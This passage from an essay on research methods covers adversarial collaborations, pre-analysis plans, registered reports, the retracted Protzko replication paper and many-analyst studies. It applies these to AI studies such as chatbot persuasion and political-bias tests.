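A more serious objection came from outside. The paper says that the suffering of "the unhappy group" diminishes as income rises to $100,000 but hardly at all after that. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, reply that the data contain no such group, because the unhappiest 15% of people with incomes of $50,000 and the unhappiest 15% with incomes of $200,000 are different people. To conclude that money stops helping the unhappy, one must assume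 that income causes the difference in happiness and that people keep their place in the happiness ranking when their income changes. The analysis did not adjust for any other differences between rich and poor. Killingsworth and colleagues stated that they were only describing associations, but Rohrer and Wenz think such disclaimers do little good when the paper opens by asking whether larger incomes make people happier. *Studying average associations between income and survey responses on happiness* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, gave a similar warning.

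Kahneman and Killingsworth had no reason to challenge an assumption they shared. A joint study therefore still needs a critic from neither camp, preferably before the data come in. In a persuasion study, for example, both camps might assume that people who say they will vote for a candidate will turn out.

### Where the sides still differ

The 2001 collaboration was about a well-known puzzle. People read a description of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They are then asked how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, or how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second number can't be larger than the first, but people who see only one of the questions tend to give larger answers to the second. Kahneman thought they were judging by how well Linda fits a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups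 added together. He predicted that a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", would remove the mistake, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

These were the average estimates for 100 women like Linda:

| | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one unrelated question as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no unrelated question | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
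| Experiment 3: five unrelated questions | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. The two further experiments produced a pattern nobody had expected. Hertwig's dropped the unrelated question, which asked how many of the women were high school teachers, and his prediction came true. Kahneman's added more unrelated questions, and the mistake returned even with the clearer wording.

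Each man then wrote his own section. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome the stereotype. They still disagreed about the main question. Kahneman thought Experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively ruled out the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say. Readers can at least see exactly where the two disagree, which is hard to do with an exchange of hostile articles.

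Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. They did not find the mistake for James, a second character the original team had also used. This favours Kahneman on the original point of dispute, but getting this evidence took an independent team and 20 years.

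### The record in psychology and economics

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, and Latham's found little difference. When the two compared methods, with Locke present, they noticed a difference that their published articles had left out. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, whereas Erez's just told people what score to reach. After four joint experiments, they agreed that a goal set by someone else works as well as a shared one if that person "sells" it rather than just announcing it. This is close to Latham's original position, though it also helps to explain Erez's results. SIOP notes that the two did not resolve everything and that each added a commentary, but this remains one of the clearest successes of collaboration between opponents.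 It also suggests that AI researchers could start by swapping the full instructions that their participants and chatbots received.

In economics, *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) examined whether buyers think of the money they spend as a loss or as a gain they have passed up. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which is called *loss aversion*, so buyers will offer less for a mug if they feel its price as a loss. A group of British economists thought buyers feel it as a loss, while Kahneman's earlier work favoured the passed-up gain. The joint results broadly supported the British group, but Kahneman does not seem to have been persuaded. *When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains*, a commentary on other experiments that he ran with Nathan Novemsky, describes those experiments as again finding no loss aversion for money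 in purchases.

Richard Wiseman, a skeptic about psychic powers, and Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent, tested whether people can sense that someone is watching them over a video link. In their first two joint studies, the participants Schlitz worked with showed a small physical response to being watched and Wiseman's did not, even though both researchers used the same equipment and procedure. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) reported a third study, designed to find out why, which found no effect for either researcher. Wiseman remained a skeptic and Schlitz a proponent. The first two results could have been due to chance, a subtle flaw or, as a believer might argue, the experimenter's attitude. One agreed experiment may not settle an argument, since after two of them each side still had a result that favored its view.

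*How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan et al., 2020) describes a longer project by three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind at once. The laboratories spent several years testing how well people remember letters while doing arithmetic. They preregistered their predictions, and two laboratories ran each study at the same time. None of the senior researchers adopted a rival's theory, but their theories became more alike because the researchers all had to explain the same results.

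The largest test so far compared two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays an important role in this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated structure, which its supporters locate mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. The Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. It did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted. It also did not find the burst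 of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared, but neither camp abandoned its theory.

The fiercest reaction came from a third group. In September 2023, after the team announced early results, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the media were treating it as a leading theory, and that the experiments had tested predictions only loosely connected to its core. Others found the word "pseudoscience" unfair. The choice of opponents had itself become controversial, because a joint study implies that both positions deserve to be taken seriously. A study of political bias in chatbots that pairs one Democrat with one Republican could cause the same resentment among people who think the real dispute lies elsewhere.

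### Politically charged disputes

When a research question is political, some of the audience cares which side wins. Clark, Isch and colleagues argue in *Assume a can opener* that designing studies with opponents is especially necessary when a debate is politically charged and has high policy stakes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and coauthor of the paper, has also been cautious about whether the method will work when the researchers themselves are tied to political constituencies. Four collaborations, all between academics, give some evidence.

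Chadly Stern and Jarret Crawford's *Ideological conflict and prejudice* (2021) addresses an old argument over whether prejudice works differently on the left and the right. Some psychologists think conservatives are more prone to it. Others think liberals and conservatives are about equally hostile to groups that disagree with them, and that earlier researchers mostly asked about groups conservatives dislike. Stern and Crawford examined several ways political disagreement might be linked to prejudice and checked whether each worked the same way for both camps. This design can show where the camps differ and where they don't, but it doesn't give one overall answer.

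Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, asked who is worst at changing their mind when they see evidence. One camp expected conservatives to be worst, another expected people at both extremes to be, and a third expected no difference between left and right. In two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 times in 100. People at the extremes were also slightly more rigid, though not on every measure. Supporters of the first two theories could each have claimed a statistically significant victory. The team instead concluded that the effects were too small to justify broad claims about either theory, which like-minded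 researchers would have been under much less pressure to acknowledge.

In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, Ceci, Kahn and Williams (2023) reviewed two decades of research on American universities. They found that tenure-track women and men fared about equally in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and that women had an advantage in hiring. They also found bias against women in teaching ratings and a pay gap, though a smaller one than people often claim. These results don't fully support either political side, and reporting the six areas separately is more useful than giving a single answer about whether science is sexist.

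Skeptics still have grounds for complaint. A review's result depends heavily on which studies the reviewers include and how they weigh them. The three reviewers had also already published a long review of women in science together in 2014, with a fourth author. Someone who believes that bias against women pervades science might not regard any of them as representing their side. This is no reason to think the findings are wrong, but it limits how much credibility they gain from the label "adversarial".

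*On the efficacy of accuracy prompts across partisan lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of the four to research on AI persuasion. An accuracy prompt is a request to consider whether a headline is true before deciding what to share online. One team had found that these prompts improve what people share, while another had argued that they do little for conservatives. The two teams pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, varying the definition of "Republican" and the rules for excluding people.

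In all 70 analyses, the prompts made Republicans and conservatives better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones, which is strong evidence against the claim that prompts do nothing for them. It was less clear whether the prompts worked better for Democrats. That difference was significant in half of the analyses, and it appeared for prompts that asked people to rate a single headline, which one team had named as the critical test. The results therefore supported part of each team's position. A campaigner could still quote only the favorable part, but would have to ignore the rest of a paper that both teams had signed.

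The teams had years of existing experiments to pool. Researchers studying a new chatbot won't have that data, but they can copy how Martel and colleagues separated two questions that the public argument had conflated. "Does it work on Republicans?" and "Does it work equally well on both parties?" had different answers, and the answers could easily differ for a chatbot's power to persuade too.

### What participants say

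Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the collaborations replied. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these said each theory held under different conditions, and one respondent objected that scientists' beliefs are irrelevant to science. Nobody said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five people complained their adversary had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

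Mixed results are to be expected, because most disputes that last for years probably have something to be said on both sides. Kahneman thought it healthy that both sides made wrong predictions in each of his first three experimental collaborations, because each side had pushed for tests that would embarrass the other. But if the results were mixed, some people should have found that the evidence favoured their opponent, and none of the 29 survey respondents reported that. Motivated reasoning must be part of the explanation, unless the losers didn't answer the survey.

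Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. Serious conflict was rare. Most thought the resulting paper was better than their others, and none thought it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, although nine of those would want the right partner or question. A surprising number said the experience had made them more skeptical of behavioural science in general, because they had seen how easily a design can favour one answer.

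The survey has a severe selection problem, which Isch and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the replies are a poor basis for judging the method. The researchers found one project that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately, but nobody from a failed project answered.

The encouraging figure is weak evidence because 58 of the 87 people contacted did not reply. Only 27 are known to be willing to try again, which is 31%, but the share would be 98% if everyone who did not reply felt the same way. The data don't show where the true share falls in that range, and the 87 exclude people whose collaborations collapsed without leaving a trace. The figures on changed beliefs have the further weakness of relying on people's memories of how open-minded they and their opponents were. Tetlock and Clark are also advocates of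 the method. A better survey would register projects when they begin, record participants' beliefs before and after, and count every project that collapses.

### How a joint study goes wrong

A team that wants an easy win can recruit a weak opponent. For instance, an AI company hoping to reassure people about biological risks could invite a critic with mild concerns and no laboratory experience. The clearest sign of a weak opponent is a recorded prediction that roughly matches the team's or is far from what other skeptics have published. Other signs are that the opponent has never published on the question, depends on the team for work, or joined after the design was complete. It helps if the arbiter, rather than the team, asks critics to suggest opponents.

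A compromise can also produce a study that doesn't test the disagreement. Suppose a proponent expects a chatbot to shift voting intentions by 4 points among paid volunteers straight after a conversation. The skeptic doubts there would be any effect among unpaid voters a month later. They compromise by measuring paid volunteers after a week, when both expect a shift of about 1.5 points. Any result would be about as likely on one view as on the other, so neither would have a reason to change their mind. They should notice this before they start, because their predictions overlap and neither can name a result that would count against their view. Running the two original tests side by side would be better.

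Leading critics sometimes refuse to collaborate. Kahneman once proposed a joint study to two friends who had attacked his work. Both declined, one because he thought a controversy would be more interesting. When Kahneman worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition, people in both camps objected to their cooperating at all. In 2003 Kahneman suggested that journal editors make critics and their targets attempt a constructive exchange. Such procedures were still rare in 2024, as Cory Clark noted in a thread that the psychologist Lee Jussim quotes in *Adversarial Collaborations*.

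Readers can spot refusals by comparing a paper's authors with the critics it cites. A critic may refuse because joint studies take time or because the proposed test seems unfair, so a refusal doesn't prove that the critic is afraid of the answer. The team should publish the invitation and any reasons the critic is willing to give, and offer a smaller role, such as commenting on the design. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a less prominent collaborator of the critic instead. That brings in the critic's perspective but makes it easier for the critic to disown the result.

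When opponents design AI research together, the most common problem may be that it takes too long. Kahneman and Treisman took eight years to publish their experiments, and Kahneman and Klein took six or seven to write one paper. The consciousness researchers published their plan in 2021 and their main results in 2025. Even the happiness paper, which used existing data, took more than nine months from submission to publication. An AI model can become obsolete in less time than that. A study has taken too long if the model has been replaced while the sides are still negotiating, or if nobody uses the chatbot any more by the time the paper is written.

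If a chatbot from 2025 helped novices in the laboratory, later ones probably would too, unless their makers had added safeguards. A finding of no help is much weaker evidence about later models. A team can therefore save time by agreeing on everything except the model, naming the newest one on the day recruitment starts, and posting the result before a journal publishes it. The agreement should also commit both sides to repeating the test on a later model, with the same arbiter and threshold, so that they don't have to negotiate again.

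## Committing to the analysis in advance

Opponents who have agreed on a measure can still disagree about whom to exclude, what to adjust for and when to stop recruiting. To prevent this, they can write an *analysis plan* that fixes those choices and submit it to a public registry, which dates the plan and keeps a copy that nobody can secretly change. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from a network of political scientists, lists better study design and openness among the purposes of a plan.

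Researchers use the word "preregistered" loosely. In psychology it normally means that a team filed an analysis plan. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) explains that in economics a team can register a trial by filling in a few brief fields, and that only about half attach a plan. A registered report goes further than either because a journal's referees must approve the plan.

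### What a binding plan contains

The economist Ben Olken suggested a test for whether a plan is precise enough: two programmers, each given the plan, should be able to prepare the data for the main variables without asking questions and get the same answer. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, applied this test to 195 plans that political scientists and economists filed between 2011 and 2016.

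The table below shows entries that would fail and entries that would pass. They are based on the invented voting study from earlier, which has a threshold of 2 percentage points.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "AI affects political attitudes." | Talking to a chatbot that argues for candidate A raises the share of people who intend to vote for A, compared with talking to the same chatbot about cooking. |
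| Primary outcome | "Support for the candidate" | Answer to "Who would you vote for if the election were today?", asked seven days later. A counts as 1 and anything else, including "don't know", as 0. |
| Sample size and stopping | "About 20,000 people, funds permitting" | 10,000 registered voters in each group. Recruitment ends at that number or on 30 September, whichever comes first. Nobody compares the groups before then. |
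| Exclusions | "We will remove low-quality responses." | Remove duplicate accounts and anyone who fails either of two attention checks, both given before random assignment. Remove nobody afterwards. |
| Missing answers | No entry | Analyse everyone who answers after seven days. Also report the result with the missing people counted as keeping their original voting intention. |
| Analysis | "Regression with standard controls" | Linear regression of the outcome on the assigned group, adjusting only for voting intention before the conversation, with robust standard errors and a 95% confidence interval. |
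| Other outcomes | "We will also look at trust and turnout." | Trust in A and intention to vote at all are secondary outcomes, each tested at p < 0.025. |
| Verdict | "A significant result will support the hypothesis." | Support for an effect that matters: the whole interval is above 2 points. No support: the whole interval is below 2. Inconclusive: the interval includes 2. |

The stopping rule limits the false positives that come from repeatedly checking the data. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, and the team tests the data after each fifth of the participants, planning to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. The team then has about a 14% chance of announcing an effect, rather than the 5% it would have with a single test at the end. A team can look early if it sets the dates in advance and uses a stricter threshold.

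Exclusions can cause a worse problem if they depend on anything that happens after the conversation. For example, the chatbot might annoy the candidate's firmest opponents, who then click through the remaining questions without reading them. If the team drops everyone who fails a later attention check, it removes these opponents from the chatbot group but not from the comparison group, and the chatbot appears to have won votes.

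Splitting the 5% threshold between the two secondary outcomes keeps the chance of any false positive among them to 5% at most. Ofosu and Posner found that only 29% of the plans with more than five hypotheses included a commitment to correct for multiple tests. Of all the plans, 8% listed more than 50 hypotheses.

Both sides should work out the consequences of the verdict rule before they sign. With about 9,000 people per group answering the final question, the interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. An estimate above 3.5 would count as support and one below 0.5 as no support, so most plausible results would be inconclusive. If the team adjusts for earlier voting intention, and people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the interval narrows to about 0.9 points either side and the inconclusive range shrinks to between about 1.1 and 2.9. An estimate of 1 point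 would then be statistically significant, and under the vague entry the team could have announced it as a success, but under the verdict rule it would count as no support because the whole interval lies below 2.

Researchers are much better at specifying what they hope to find than how they will handle problems with the data. Ofosu and Posner judged that 90% of the pre-analysis plans they reviewed had clear hypotheses and 77% had a clearly defined primary outcome. But only 68% gave the exact statistical model, 25% covered missing data and 8% covered outliers. In 44%, it was unclear how many variables the researchers would adjust for. Templates with a separate question about each choice restrict researchers more than blank forms do.

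A good plan takes time. Ofosu and Posner also surveyed researchers in two networks, and 88% of respondents typically spent at least a week on a plan, including 26% who spent more than a month. Most thought the time was worth it, and about eight in ten said that writing a plan had led them to improve the study. But the 155 respondents were less than a quarter of those contacted, and researchers who liked writing plans were probably more likely to reply.

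### When the model changes

An AI study needs an unusually detailed description of the treatment, because a company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. The plan should name the exact version, ideally a dated release rather than a label such as "latest", which the company can attach to a new model. It should also include the full instructions the team gives the chatbot, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and whether it can search the web or remember earlier conversations. During the study, the team should record the date of every conversation and keep the transcript, so that anyone can check what participants read.

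Testing a company's public app is more realistic than testing a fixed version, but the company may change the app's hidden instructions without telling anyone. A model that the team runs on its own computers stays the same, though a skeptic may object that it isn't the one people use. Either option is acceptable, but the two sides should choose together before the study starts.

They also need a rule for what happens if the company withdraws the model halfway through. Even eight weeks, the length of the biology trial, is long enough for that. The voting study might use this rule:

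> If the company withdraws or changes the model before 5,000 people have taken part, we will start again with its replacement and report the first group separately. If this happens later, we will stop recruiting and base the verdict on those who used the original.

The withdrawal must trigger the rule, not anything the team has noticed in the results. If the team ignored the change of model and pooled all the results, the average might describe neither model. For example, if the old model shifts votes by 1 point, the new one shifts them by 4, and half of the participants use each, the study will find a shift of about 2.5. The comparison with the cooking group would still be fair, provided the team assigned people to both groups throughout. If it had filled one group in September and the other in October, nobody could separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of the update or the month's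 news.

To catch unannounced changes to the model, a team can send it the same 50 questions every day and compare the answers, having decided beforehand how big a difference counts as a change. If another AI model grades the participants' work or the chatbot's answers, the team has to keep that model's version and instructions fixed too, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the work or answers it grades.

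A team may try 50 prompts on pilot volunteers and keep the most persuasive, as long as it then freezes that prompt, tests it on new people and reports how many it tried. Trying all 50 in the main study and reporting only the most persuasive would be the same mistake as choosing the best of the 24 tests described earlier. Some chatbots may also refuse to argue for a candidate. People who met a refusal should stay in their randomly assigned group, because if they were removed, the chatbot's behaviour would affect who was left in it.

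A dated plan proves much less in a study that has no human participants. Someone who wants to show that a model leans left can ask it hundreds of political questions in an afternoon, choose the ones that give the desired answer, and then file a plan to ask only those. The registry entry would show that the plan came before the published run, but not that it came before the first run. To ensure that the team has not already seen the answers, it can commit to testing a model that nobody has released yet, or the arbiter can write or draw the final questions after the team files its method.

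### Changes to the plan

No plan anticipates everything, and it would be foolish to follow one that has turned out to contain an error. The team can depart from it if it keeps a public log. Each entry needs the date, the change, the reason, and whether anyone had seen outcome data by then. Where possible, the team should report the result both ways. For the voting study, an entry might read:

> 14 September. The survey software recorded no answers for 212 people on 12 September. We will treat their answers as missing. Nobody has compared the groups yet. We will also report a second result that counts these people as keeping their original intention.

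A research group that expects to run a series of studies can also write a standing set of default rules for such accidents and refer to it in each plan. Only 3% of the plans that Ofosu and Posner read referred to such a set.

A planned analysis is *confirmatory*, because the data could have contradicted a prediction that was already fixed. An analysis someone thinks of after seeing the data is *exploratory*. Suppose the voting study finds nothing overall, but someone then notices a 6-point shift among voters under 30. The shift might be real and important, but with enough subgroups, one will usually stand out by chance. The team should report it under a separate heading, say roughly how many subgroups it looked at, and keep the result out of the headline until a new study has tested it.

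### The medical precedent

Medical trials show how much results can change when researchers have to commit to an outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by one institute of the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Before publication, researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on a site that required them to name their primary outcome.

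Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome measure after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of the trials as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several rival explanations for the drop in trials finding a benefit. The later trials didn't compare treatments with tougher alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies helped fund or supply nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. The drop also appears among trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes. By a rough count of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of 14 of these found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. So the drop isn't explained by the possibility that earlier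 researchers more often measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure, which are easier to improve than survival.

Even so, all these trials began registering at about the same time, so there are no unregistered trials from the same years to compare them with. Journals also tightened their reporting standards in that period, and approvals of new heart drugs were falling from about 1998, possibly because fewer good treatments were left to find. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but nobody can say how much.

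### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Authors choose their format, and some may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as other people's findings that they want to replicate. That could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a 96% success rate would require psychologists to be right nearly every time and their studies to almost never miss an effect. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible cause of the gap is that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both.

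Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record in psychology than registered reports do. Preregistered studies tend to have larger samples than unregistered ones on similar topics, but the evidence is mixed on whether they have fewer positive results. With a registered report, the journal promises to publish before the results are known, so researchers have less to gain from a positive result. Referees can also object to the plan while there is still time to change it.

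The format has practical drawbacks. *Comparative Political Studies* reviewed articles without their results for a 2016 special issue, and its editors concluded that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. A pilot at the *Journal of Development Economics* went better, although referees found it hard to judge a study without seeing its results. For AI research, the main drawback is the delay before data collection, so the team should ask the journal to leave the choice of model open until recruitment starts.

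### Registration with and without a plan

Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Eighty-three of the articles covered trials that had been registered before they ended, and 44 of those 83 also had an analysis plan on file. Brodeur and colleagues could therefore compare registration alone with registration plus a plan.

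They used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones. A ratio of 1 would mean both were equally likely to be published.

| Trials | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| All registered trials | 1.65 |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a plan | 1.38 |

They also counted the results just on either side of p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. If researchers report whatever they find, the two counts should be similar. If there are many more on the significant side, some researchers have probably adjusted their analyses or withheld results. Registration alone made almost no difference to the share of these near-threshold results that were significant. But among registered trials, that share was about 10 percentage points lower for those with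 a plan than for those without one.

The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that plans work and registration alone doesn't. Trials with a plan did not do significantly better on the threshold test than unregistered trials. Much of the difference between trials with a plan and trials registered without one arises because the second group looks worse than unregistered trials, and it seems unlikely that registering makes anyone less honest. Perhaps teams that feel under pressure to produce a positive result register for appearances and avoid committing themselves further. The difference also disappeared at the looser threshold of p = 0.10. Brodeur and colleagues call their comparison exploratory, partly because they thought of it after filing their own plan. They also warn that plans might do less good if journals required them.

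Their close reading of the registrations helps explain why registration alone achieves so little. About a third of the results in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some entries were as broad as "female empowerment" or "business practices", which would let a team choose almost any measure later.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

Researchers don't always follow the plans they file. Ofosu and Posner could compare 93 of their 195 plans with a finished paper. In 61% of these cases, the researchers reported all their primary hypotheses. The median paper left out a quarter of the hypotheses in its plan, counting secondary ones. In 18% of the papers, researchers tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, and most didn't disclose this. Researchers changed the statistical model in 14 cases and disclosed the change in only one.

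Audits in psychology have found similar problems. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found undisclosed departures from the plan in almost all of them. In a later audit, described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their preregistration.

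These figures don't show how often the departures changed a conclusion. Many were probably harmless, and some hypotheses are cut because an editor wants a shorter article. But unless researchers disclose their changes, readers can't tell the harmless ones from the convenient ones.

Few people check whether a paper followed its plan. Only 39% of the researchers in Ofosu and Posner's survey said that a journal's referee had ever mentioned their plan, and 34% said they had consulted the plan of a paper they were refereeing. An opponent who helped design the study has both the knowledge and the motive to check. Researchers could also, with very little effort, publish a table that matches every claim in the paper's summary to the relevant line of the plan and marks the claims that have none.

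### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023, a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to show how much these practices help. Protzko and colleagues, working in four laboratories, tried to replicate 16 newly discovered effects using large samples, preregistration and open materials. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, compared with the roughly half that *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* later found for ordinary papers. The team included prominent reformers, among them Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science. *The reforms are working*, published by the center, presented the result as showing that low replicability is not inevitable.

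The paper contained the sentence "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered", with a link. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, followed the link and found two planning documents, which she described in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023). One covered an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the other covered exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. Neither appeared to describe the main analysis of how often findings replicate.

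*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024) reported that the team had originally set out to test a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon might make it weaker. The tests found no support for this. The team moved most of those results to the supplement and focused its paper on the replication rate, though it had not registered that measure or its analysis in advance. It also counted successes generously. A replication counted as a success if it reached statistical significance in the predicted direction, even if its result didn't match the first study's, and laboratories' replications of their own findings were included.

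The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. Its reasons included "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The researchers said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*).

Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, argued in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that retraction was clearly right. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with her criticisms but replied that a great many papers have similar faults and are never retracted. Another reader pointed out that referees had raised several of the problems, but the journal published the paper anyway.

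The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects were false or that the practices are useless. Even with a perfect plan, the study could not have shown that the practices caused the high success rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without them. Skeptics can learn from the case that experts on preregistration published a false claim about their own preregistration in a leading journal, and that outsiders found the problem by opening the files. Anyone who relies on the word "preregistered" should also open the files and check that they include the claim in the paper's title.

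### What a plan cannot fix

Preregistration doesn't correct a measure or a question that was slanted from the beginning. A company could preregister a biology trial that gives novices a weak, outdated chatbot, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report no uplift. Someone who wanted a chatbot to look politically biased could preregister a study that uses only questions on which one party disputes well-established facts. In both cases, preregistration would make a misleading study look more trustworthy, which is one more reason to have an opponent approve the plan first.

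Preregistration also cannot detect invented data, and it gives only partial protection against unpublished studies. A registry lets readers see that a team registered five studies and published one, but only 38% of the researchers Ofosu and Posner surveyed had ever searched a registry to see what others had started. Some researchers keep their plans private, and only 58% of those Ofosu and Posner asked for a copy were willing to share one.

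Gelman thinks preregistration can improve good science but can't make bad science good. He thinks its main benefit is indirect, because people have less reason to run a sloppy study if they can't extract an impressive result from it. Hullman became more pessimistic after the Protzko case and now warns against trusting anyone who says a few simple rituals will make results solid.

### The argument that preregistration is redundant

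Some critics go further and argue that preregistration is redundant. They say a strong theory implies a definite prediction, and anyone can check the reasoning whether or not it was filed first. But a weak theory is compatible with many predictions and many ways of testing them, so filing one in advance doesn't make it a better test, and a correct prediction gives the theory little support. On this view, psychologists should put their effort into better theories. *Psychological Science Needs to Re-orient from a Data Primacy*, a comment on the Protzko retraction, calls for the field to put theory first.

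Another objection is statistical. Devezer and colleagues used formal methods to dispute some popular rules of the reform movement, including the rule that researchers must never use the same data twice. A team that runs 24 tests and reports the best one can still control its false positives if it discloses all 24 and requires that one to reach p < 0.002 (0.05 ÷ 24). *The torture of straw men*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by a defender of similar rules, replied that the critics had attacked claims he didn't quite make.

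The first argument has some force against experiments meant to support a grand theory of the mind, but much less against most of the AI studies that people fight over. Whether ten minutes with a chatbot moves votes by 2 points is a question about the size of an effect, and the answer matters even if nobody has a theory to explain it. Weak theory also makes commitment more necessary, because it leaves more reasonable analyses to choose from. The correction for 24 tests in the statistical objection is valid, but it depends on knowing that 24 tests were run. The team may have lost count, and even if it hasn't, a skeptic can't know the number without a record made before the results came in.

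The critics are right that the analysis a team preregisters may be an arbitrary choice among several good ones. Two opponents could agree to adjust only for earlier voting intention, follow their plan exactly, and never learn that also adjusting for age and party would have changed their conclusion.

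## Giving the same data to many analysts

Opponents who have agreed on one analysis can learn how much their result depends on it by giving the data to people who had no part in choosing it. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer one question from the same data and the organisers publish every answer. If 40 teams with different habits and opinions all find that a chatbot shifted votes, a skeptic can't easily blame the result on one team's statistical model. If half of them find no effect, the original team was too confident, because its confidence interval allowed for chance errors in the data but not for the team's choice of analysis.

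### How organisers run one

The best-documented example on a political subject began in 2018, when Nate Breznau and two other social scientists invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Teams had one to three members, and the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who completed the tasks (Borjas and Breznau, 2026, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*). This promise gave the teams less reason than usual to look for an exciting result.

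Before anyone analysed the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and whether they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare. The answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08), according to *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). Organisers of an AI persuasion study should ask analysts both which policy they favour and what they expect to find, since someone can want strict rules for political chatbots and still expect a small effect.

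Every team began by reproducing a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit with surveys from 1985 to 2016. Starting from the same study gave the teams a similar grounding, but it may have nudged them towards its finding of no effect.

Participants also rated one another's methods. Four or five of them scored a written description of each planned model from 1 to 7, without knowing whose model it was or what results it gave. An old experiment that Borjas and Breznau describe gives good reason to hide the results. Psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in whether they reported that student activists were better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version that favoured the activists.

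Finally, the organisers have to combine the answers. The median team submitted 12 models and the busiest tenth submitted 36 or more, so Borjas and Breznau gave each team the same total weight. Adding more teams doesn't reduce sampling error, a limit that people often miss. All the teams analysed the same survey respondents, so if those respondents were unusual by chance, the error affected every team's results.

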